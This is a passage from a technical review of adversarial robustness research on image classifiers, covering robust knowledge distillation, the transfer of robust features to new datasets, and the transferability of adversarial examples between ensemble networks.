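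This difference makes sense. Yang and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are only 54 levels apart. Regions of 32 levels around them overlap, so training with fixed targets can require two different outputs for the same image. The teacher gives only one output for that image, so training the student to match it avoids the conflict. However, Huang and colleagues didn't measure how smooth their students were. AdaAD also searches for perturbations that make the student and teacher disagree, rather than for the most damaging ones, so its training examples may just be easier to fit.

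### Images that the student can't learn robustly

Huang and colleagues also found that more robust teachers didn't produce more robust ARD students. A teacher with 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack produced a ResNet-18 student with 48.6%, while a teacher with 57.7% produced a student with 48.1%. Lee and Chung trace such failures to particular training images.

One study trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each. It tested each network at the epoch when its accuracy on attacked test images was highest. A training image counted as robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack. Of the 50,000 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a 34-layer WideResNet. Attack size mattered even more. For ResNet-18, only 38 images were unlearnable at 2/255, compared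 with 7,865 at 10/255.

Training can eventually fit these images, but Lee and Chung argue that it does so by memorising them. They shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training. The network fitted almost all the shuffled labels under attack, and its robustness on test images rose and then declined just as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the same number of labels among learnable images made the network much worse. This is good evidence that the network learned very little of general use from the unlearnable images.

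The decline is an example of robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 lost robustness on 10.2% of test images between its best epoch and its last. Overfitting had reduced the input margins of these images, but the final network still labelled more than 95% of them correctly without an attack.

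### Why a confident teacher makes it worse

Lee and Chung prove how this can happen in a simplified two-class task. Each input has several patches, one containing a signal that determines the label and the rest containing random noise. The student is a two-layer network. Most training inputs have a signal u, which the student can detect. A few have a different signal v, which it can't detect because the theory fixes the relevant weights at zero. Lee and Chung compare two teachers, both robust and confident about inputs with u. The "good" teacher can't detect v and assigns each class a probability of 50% on those inputs. The "bad" teacher detects v and is almost certain of the correct label.

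Let z be the student's score for the correct class minus its score for the other, σ(z) the probability this gives the correct class, and q the teacher's probability for that class. The derivative of the distillation loss with respect to z is

σ(z) − q.

For an input with v, the student starts near z = 0, where σ(z) is 0.5. With the good teacher, q is also 0.5, so the derivative is close to 0. With the bad teacher, q is close to 1 and the derivative is about −0.5, so training keeps pushing the score up. Since the student can't use v, it can only raise the score by memorising the noise in that input. Training on the true label corresponds to q = 1, so the bad teacher has almost the same effect as training without a teacher.

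The student learns u with either teacher. With the good teacher, its error under attack on new inputs with u approaches zero, and this holds for at least as long as the student would take to memorise the noise with the bad teacher. With the bad teacher, the student does memorise the noise, which makes its output steep in directions that affect neither teacher's output. An attacker can then add the memorised noise pattern to a new input and overpower the signal, so the error is at least about 50%.

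Several assumptions limit how far the theory applies to real networks. It assumes that the student cannot detect v, rather than deriving this from the student's size. It also requires the input dimension to be at least on the order of the square of the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10 that would be 2.5 billion, whereas the actual dimension is 3,072. The theory allows only a handful of inputs to have the signal v, but about 10% of CIFAR-10 is unlearnable for ResNet-18. Finally, the training attacks change only the signal patch, so they never penalise the student for relying on noise. Attacking every patch might reduce the memorisation.

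### Tests with real teachers

The same pattern appears on real images. Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. As this share rose, a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher or with a confident one became less robust on test images, while one trained with a less confident teacher kept a stable level of robustness.

They measured a teacher's confidence by the entropy of its predictions on attacked versions of the unlearnable images. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. The table compares four teachers, each with a ResNet-18 student. The teachers are named after the first authors of the papers that introduced them, and their own accuracies are under AutoAttack at 8/255.

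| Teacher | Teacher under attack | Teacher's entropy | Student at 2/255 | Student at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 56.9% | 1.91 | 80.2% | 55.5% |
| Rebuffi | 64.2% | 1.58 | 81.4% | 53.5% |
| Bartoldson | 73.7% | 0.87 | 79.9% | 44.4% |
| Gowal | 63.4% | 0.20 | 79.5% | 41.9% |

At 8/255, the students' robustness follows the teachers' entropy exactly, while the teachers' own robustness predicts it poorly. At 2/255, where almost no images are unlearnable, the students are within 2 points of one another. The theory predicts this pattern, which would be hard to explain if some of the teachers were simply bad at everything.

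Across 19 teachers, Lee and Chung report a correlation above 0.9 between entropy on the unlearnable images and the student's robustness. They describe the correlation between the teacher's robustness and the student's as negative in one place and negligible in another, but either way the teacher's robustness does not help in choosing a teacher.

They also tested five distillation methods with two teachers. The confident teacher had 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and an entropy of 0.06, while the uncertain one had 57.7% and 1.88. The students' average accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.7% with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the uncertain one, and their clean accuracy was about the same with both. AdaAD beat ARD by 2.5 points with the uncertain teacher, the WideResNet that Huang and colleagues had used, but by only 0.4 points with the confident one.

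Late memorisation explains only part of the difference. Students of the confident teacher lost an average of 7.2 points between their most robust epoch and the last, compared with 0.5 points for students of the uncertain teacher. Adding these losses back to the final accuracies under a 20-step attack reduces the difference between the two groups from about 12.5 points to 6. Early stopping would therefore not have removed roughly half of the difference, which was already present at the most robust epoch.

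### Smoothness, confidence or capacity?

Student capacity helps explain which images cause problems, since larger networks have fewer unlearnable ones. But capacity alone can't explain the results, because the four students in the table have the same architecture and differ by almost 14 points at 8/255. The best explanation so far is that distillation fails when the teacher is confident about images that the student lacks the capacity to learn and can only memorise.

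The role of the teacher's smoothness is less clear, because these comparisons didn't include the teachers' Lipschitz constants. More robust networks tend to be smoother, so the poor results from very robust teachers suggest that smoothness alone isn't enough. But smoothness is hard to separate from confidence, because an uncertain teacher may have smoother probabilities even if it is less robust. For example, a teacher that spreads its probability over seven classes has less room to change its outputs under a small perturbation.

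The teachers also differ in architecture and training data. Lee and Chung partly control for this by using two versions of the same ResNet-18 as teachers, one from its most robust epoch and one from the end of training. The earlier version reduced robust overfitting in the student and the later version increased it. However, the later version was also less robust, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

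A more direct test would take one confident teacher and flatten its probabilities only on the unlearnable images. Raising the usual distillation temperature wouldn't do this, because it divides the logits of both networks, so a student that matched its teacher perfectly would still be as confident as the teacher.

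## Do smoother networks transfer better to new tasks?

Some of the robustness of smooth features carries over to a new task, as long as the new classifier's weights are small. Smooth features don't guarantee better accuracy. In a comparison on twelve image datasets, features from adversarially trained networks raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, but by less than half a point on the flower, pet and texture datasets. Adversarial training changes other properties of a network besides smoothness, and the experiments don't separate the effects.

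### A new head on frozen features

If we freeze a feature extractor with Lipschitz constant L and train a new linear head on its features, the new classifier has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖W‖·L. Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the head's weight matrix, which is also the head's Lipschitz constant. With L = 4, the bound is 2 if ‖W‖ is 0.5 and 20 if ‖W‖ is 5. Smoothness carries over only if the head can separate the new classes without large weights.

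Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, replace the global constant with the distance that an attack can actually move the features of each image. Let y be the predicted class, and let W_j be the weight vector for class j. The label can't change if the features move by less than the smallest value of

(logit_y − logit_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖ over all other classes j.

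The cat photograph has logits of 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "fox". Suppose the weight vector for "cat" lies 1.5 from the one for "dog" and 2 from the one for "fox". Dividing each logit gap by the matching distance gives 3/1.5 = 2 and 6/2 = 3, so the label cannot change while the features move by less than 2. This is the same margin certificate, applied only to the last layer.

They also bound the effect on the loss. Cross-entropy changes by at most twice the largest change in any logit, so an attack raises the average loss by at most

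2 · (length of the longest weight vector in W) · (average largest movement of the features).

Nern and colleagues tested this by taking robust networks trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and fitting new heads for three other datasets. The bound held in all six cases but was 12 to 55 times as large as the measured rise in loss under attack. With the CIFAR-100 network and a CIFAR-10 head, for example, the loss rose by 0.74 and the bound was 8.6.

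Penalising large weights in this head cut the length of its longest weight vector from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. Nern and colleagues present this as evidence that smaller weights preserve robustness, but some of the improvement may only reflect a change in the scale of the logits.

The same experiments show that a network can be smooth around the photographs it learned from and much steeper around other images. Under attack, the features of the ImageNet network moved by an average of 2.75 on Intel Image (scene photographs), 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). The loss rose by 0.14, 4.14 and 9.4 respectively. Almost no CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST test image met the condition for a guaranteed label, and accuracy fell steeply under attack.

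### Why smooth features needn't be accurate

None of this makes the new classifier accurate. The generalisation bound for linear scores depends on the size of the head's weights, the length of the features and the margin, and the extractor's Lipschitz constant doesn't appear in it. Smooth features help only if they also let a head with small weights separate the new classes by a large margin.

Smoother networks may transfer worse. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, give an example in which the class depends on a single pixel, which is 0 for one class and δ for the other. If a network learns during pre-training to ignore all perturbations of length ε, and δ is smaller than ε, its features no longer distinguish the classes.

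A small L doesn't make this loss inevitable. A feature equal to a thousandth of a pixel's value is extremely smooth, and the head can recover the pixel by multiplying by 1,000. But that also restores the original sensitivity, so the new classifier is accurate but no more robust.

### Robust ImageNet networks on twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50. They trained each one normally and also adversarially at nine strengths, using Euclidean perturbations of length 0.01 to 5. A perturbation of length 3 can change every pixel value in a photograph by about two levels out of 255, while one of length 0.01 can change only a single value by that much.

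The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet. The widest network had 77.9% accuracy with normal training and 69.7% at strength 3. Salman and colleagues then either trained a new linear head on the frozen features or fine-tuned the whole network on the new task. In both cases, they trained only on clean images.

The table gives the best standard and best robust result for each dataset, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the strength with the highest accuracy on frozen features in the detailed results.

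| Dataset | Frozen, standard | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust | Best strength (frozen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% | 3 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.0% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 95.7% | 0.25 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.9% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 87.9% | 0.03 |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 0.05 |
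| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 0.05 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.4% | 50.8% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 0.01 |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 0.01 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.0% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% | 0.01 |
| Textures | 70.3% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.1% | 0.03 |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 0.01 |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 0.03 |

With frozen features, the robust networks did better on every dataset, though only negligibly on the last three. Fine-tuning the whole network shrank most of these gains, leaving the robust networks 0.5 to 3 points ahead on eight datasets and practically tied on the other four. Fine-tuning can replace features that don't suit the new task, so the pretrained features matter less.

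Salman and colleagues also used the networks as starting points for locating and outlining objects in photographs, and the best robust network again beat the standard one. But on one of these tasks they compared twelve robust networks with a single standard one, which gave the robust networks more chances to do well.

Accuracy on ImageNet still matters for transfer. Salman and colleagues compared six architectures adversarially trained at strength 3, with ImageNet accuracies from 41% to 66%, and the more accurate ones also did better on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. They conclude that robustness and ImageNet accuracy both help transfer, but that adversarial training raises robustness and lowers accuracy. This would explain why a moderate strength often works best. With ResNet-50's features frozen, for example, training at strength 5 lowered accuracy on Pets from 90.9% to 76.7% and on Birdsnap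 from 48.4% to 31.0%.

### How much depends on one network

The widest network produced all the best robust results on frozen features in the detailed tables. Switching from normal training to robust training at strength 0.01 raised its average accuracy across the twelve datasets by an oddly large 4.7 points. The same change raised ResNet-50's average by 0.8 points and lowered the averages of the other two networks by 0.3 and 1.0.

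Adversarial training with perturbations of length 0.01 is very weak, and it barely changed the widest network's accuracy on ImageNet. If such weak training improved features in general, the other networks should have benefited too. Instead, the standard version of the widest network may have produced unusually poor features for these tasks.

Without the widest network, the best robust features still beat the best standard ones by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. They lead by 2 to 3 points on Aircraft, Cars and Caltech-101. On the other seven datasets, the difference is less than 1 point, with standard features slightly ahead on Flowers and SUN397. Salman and colleagues chose the strength of adversarial training with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, which removes the effect of luck in training the head. But they probably trained only one ImageNet network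 for each strength, in which case luck in pre-training could still affect the results.

### Why CIFAR gains so much

CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, and Salman and colleagues enlarged them to 224 by 224 before computing the features. To test whether resolution mattered, they shrank the images in all twelve datasets to 32 by 32 and enlarged them again. Strength 3 improved ResNet-50's frozen features on only Aircraft and the two CIFAR datasets at the original resolution, but on all twelve datasets after the images were shrunk and enlarged.

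On the Flowers dataset, the standard features gave 91.3% and the robust ones 86.5% at the original resolution. On shrunken images, the standard features gave 66.7% and the robust ones 78.3%. The flowers and labels were the same, so the loss of fine detail must account for the reversal.

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best level of robustness depends on how fine the differences between classes are. Enlarging a small image turns each pixel into a block, which increases the distances between images of different classes, so a strongly robust network ignores less of what distinguishes them. This explains why strong robustness does less harm on such images, but not why it helps. It probably helps because standard networks rely on fine details that enlarged images lack, while robust networks rely on those details less.

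Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, found evidence for this explanation. On Caltech-101, their robust network beat the standard one both when they lowered the images' resolution and when they filtered out fine detail.

### Small target datasets

Utrera and colleagues trained four ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, one normally and three adversarially. They transferred each one to six datasets, varying the number of training images and how much of the network they retrained. Including repeated runs, they produced 14,400 fine-tuned networks.

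The main comparison was between a standard network and one trained against adversarial perturbations of Euclidean size up to 3, with the last three blocks of layers retrained in each. The robust network was more accurate on all six datasets, and its advantage was largest when there were few training images. It also learned faster, and with 3,200 target images it was ahead on every dataset after 11 passes through the data. The gains were largest on SVHN (house numbers) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), which look least like ImageNet photographs.

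This comparison is more useful in practice than one with 50,000 labelled images, because people usually use transfer learning when they have little data. But digits and characters are small, simple shapes, so the results don't show that robust features would help with a few hundred photographs of similar bird species.

Retraining one or three blocks worked better than retraining nine blocks or only the head. Utrera and colleagues also found that Euclidean perturbations of length 3 gave better features than max-norm perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255. These perturbations were not equally strong, since a max-norm perturbation of 4/255 can have a Euclidean length of about 6.

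### When standard features win

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, wanted the new classifier to be robust as well as accurate. They froze the features, trained only a new head on clean images, and then attacked the resulting classifier. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 5/255 for the ImageNet networks and 8/255 for the others.

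| Source and target | Features | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | Robust | 88.3% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | Standard | 72.8% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | Robust | 68.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Standard | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Robust | 72.1% | 17.7% |

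Some robustness transferred in every case, as expected from the bound for frozen features. The robust ImageNet network had about 27% accuracy under attack on its own task, so the CIFAR-10 classifier kept most of that robustness. Retraining more than the last few blocks on clean images made robustness drop suddenly. The methods that gave Salman and colleagues their highest accuracies are therefore a poor choice when robustness also matters.

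On clean images, however, the standard features gave higher accuracy in every comparison. Utrera and colleagues attributed the conflict with their own results to Shafahi and colleagues' use of max-norm perturbations. Results from Salman and colleagues contradict this explanation. With max-norm training at strength 4/255, their frozen ResNet-50 features gave 93.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.2% for the standard features.

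The larger difference is in the baseline. Shafahi and colleagues' normally trained ResNet-50 features reached 90.5% on CIFAR-10, about 11 points more than the highest figure Salman and colleagues report for normally trained features, even though both used the same kind of network, source data and target data. Against the stronger baseline, Salman and colleagues' best ResNet-50 features would lead by about 4 points instead of 15.

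The procedures differed in ways that could affect this. For instance, Salman and colleagues froze the weights but let the averages in the batch normalisation layers adapt to the new images, so the "frozen" features could still change a little. I can't tell which difference matters most, but the size of the gain on CIFAR depends on how one trains the standard baseline.

The transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 is easier to explain. Both datasets have the same resolution, so robust features have no advantage from ignoring detail that is lost at lower resolution. Adversarial training had also lowered the source network's accuracy from 78.8% to 59.9%, a much larger drop than Salman and colleagues saw on ImageNet at the training strengths that transferred best.

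### Is smoothness the cause?

Adversarial training makes networks smoother near their data, but transfer doesn't simply improve with smoothness. The best strength of adversarial training was 0.05 or less on nine of Salman and colleagues' twelve datasets, and stronger training made the features worse on most of them. They didn't report Lipschitz constants, so we can't compare the gains in transfer with the change in smoothness.

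One rival explanation is that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Utrera and colleagues tested this on Stylized ImageNet, whose photographs have the textures of paintings. Without further training, the robust network classified 20.1% of these images correctly and the standard one 11.4%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 64.2% and 36.1%.

Ignoring texture doesn't fully explain the better transfer, though. Salman and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with networks trained on Stylized ImageNet to rely less on texture, and the adversarially trained ones transferred better on every dataset tested. Something else in adversarial training must help, which could be smoothness or another property of the features.

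Robust features may also be closer to the ones people use. Salman and colleagues note that one can roughly reconstruct an image from its robust features, but usually not from its standard ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues consider the resemblance to human perception an unconfirmed hypothesis. *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (2021) also attributes better transfer to the representations, a broader explanation than smoothness.

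An experiment could isolate the effect of smoothness by pre-training networks with different Lipschitz penalties, matching their ImageNet accuracy, and measuring how far their features move when the input changes slightly, relative to the typical distance between the features of unrelated images. A useful control would be a standard network pre-trained on blurred photographs. If it did as well on CIFAR as an adversarially trained network without being as smooth, smoothness would not be necessary for most of the transfer gain from adversarial training.

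### Attacks that transfer between networks

Researchers also say that an adversarial example "transfers" when it fools a network other than the one it was made for. An attacker who can't inspect a network can train a similar one, make adversarial examples for it, and try them on the original. One defence is an ensemble, in which several networks vote, but it works only if the same perturbation doesn't fool most of them.

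*LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) argues that smoothness weakens this defence. It defines the transfer rate from one network to another as the share of successful attacks on the first that also fool the second, counting only images that both networks classify correctly.

Their theoretical argument concerns the losses. If both networks' losses have Lipschitz constant L with respect to the input, a perturbation of length r changes each loss by at most Lr. Under an attack made for one of them, their average losses therefore differ by at most

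2Lr + (difference between their average losses on clean images).

Suppose two networks, each with Lipschitz constant L, give outputs that differ by 0.05 on a clean input. If an attack changes that input by at most r = 0.1, their outputs can then differ by at most 0.25 when L = 1 and 2.05 when L = 10. The responses of smoother networks to the same attack can therefore differ less.

This does not prove that the transfer rate is higher. A large L allows the two losses to differ but doesn't force them to. When L is small, the losses may also be similar because the attack fools neither network. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore call the link a conjecture and test it by experiment.

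One study trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and limited the spectral norm of every layer to a chosen value. Lowering the limit made each network more robust individually, but adversarial examples transferred between the networks more often. This happened with and without batch normalisation. The study's proposed explanation is that tighter limits narrow the range of functions the networks can learn, so the networks become more alike.

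Smoothing could also raise the transfer rate, the share of successful attacks that also fool a second network, by reducing the number of attacks that succeed in the first place. Suppose an attack on an ordinary network succeeds on 90 of 100 images, and 30 of these also fool a second network. The transfer rate is 33%. If smoothing cuts the successes to 30, of which 20 transfer, the rate doubles to 67% even though fewer images fool both networks. The remaining successes may be on ambiguous images that any network could easily be made to misclassify.

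The results for whole ensembles fit this reading. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attacked ensembles of different sizes with adversarial examples made to fool separately trained networks. The table shows the ensembles' accuracy on these images.

| Training | One network | Three networks | Nine networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Spectral norm limited to 1 | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
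| LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Limiting the spectral norm added about 10 points at every size. In this experiment, extra networks barely helped either the smooth ensemble or the ordinary one, because the separately trained networks in both shared too many weaknesses.

LOTOS addresses this by making the networks sensitive to different directions. It finds the direction that a layer in one network stretches most and penalises the corresponding layer in another network for stretching that direction too. For example, diag(1, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1) both have spectral norm 1, but a perturbation along the first coordinate moves the output of the first matrix ten times as far as that of the second. An attack along the direction that one layer stretches most then has little effect on the other layer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that penalising only the most stretched direction in each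 convolutional layer was enough.

The gains were smaller in networks with batch normalisation, where limits on the spectral norm are less exact. For ensembles of three such networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 30.3% with ordinary training, 35.2% with limited norms and 36.3% with LOTOS. With adversarial training added, the three figures were 60.1%, 60.9% and 61.7%, and the differences between them were about as large as the variation between runs.

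Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues address an apparent contradiction between their work and *TRS* (2021), an earlier method for training ensembles that uses smoothness to reduce the transfer of attacks. They explain that *TRS* limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the input, which is the sense of "smooth" used in optimisation. It also pushes the networks' gradients in different directions. Combining *TRS* with LOTOS raised accuracy under attack from 30.8% to 41.5% on CIFAR-10 but lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 12.3% to 20.7%, while clean accuracy fell by 6 points.

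A high transfer rate can also be useful. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, proposes a way to remove the influence of chosen training images from a network by fine-tuning it on adversarial examples of those images. The aim is to match a network retrained without them. In his analysis, this works better when the original network is smooth and when its adversarial examples also fool the retrained one.
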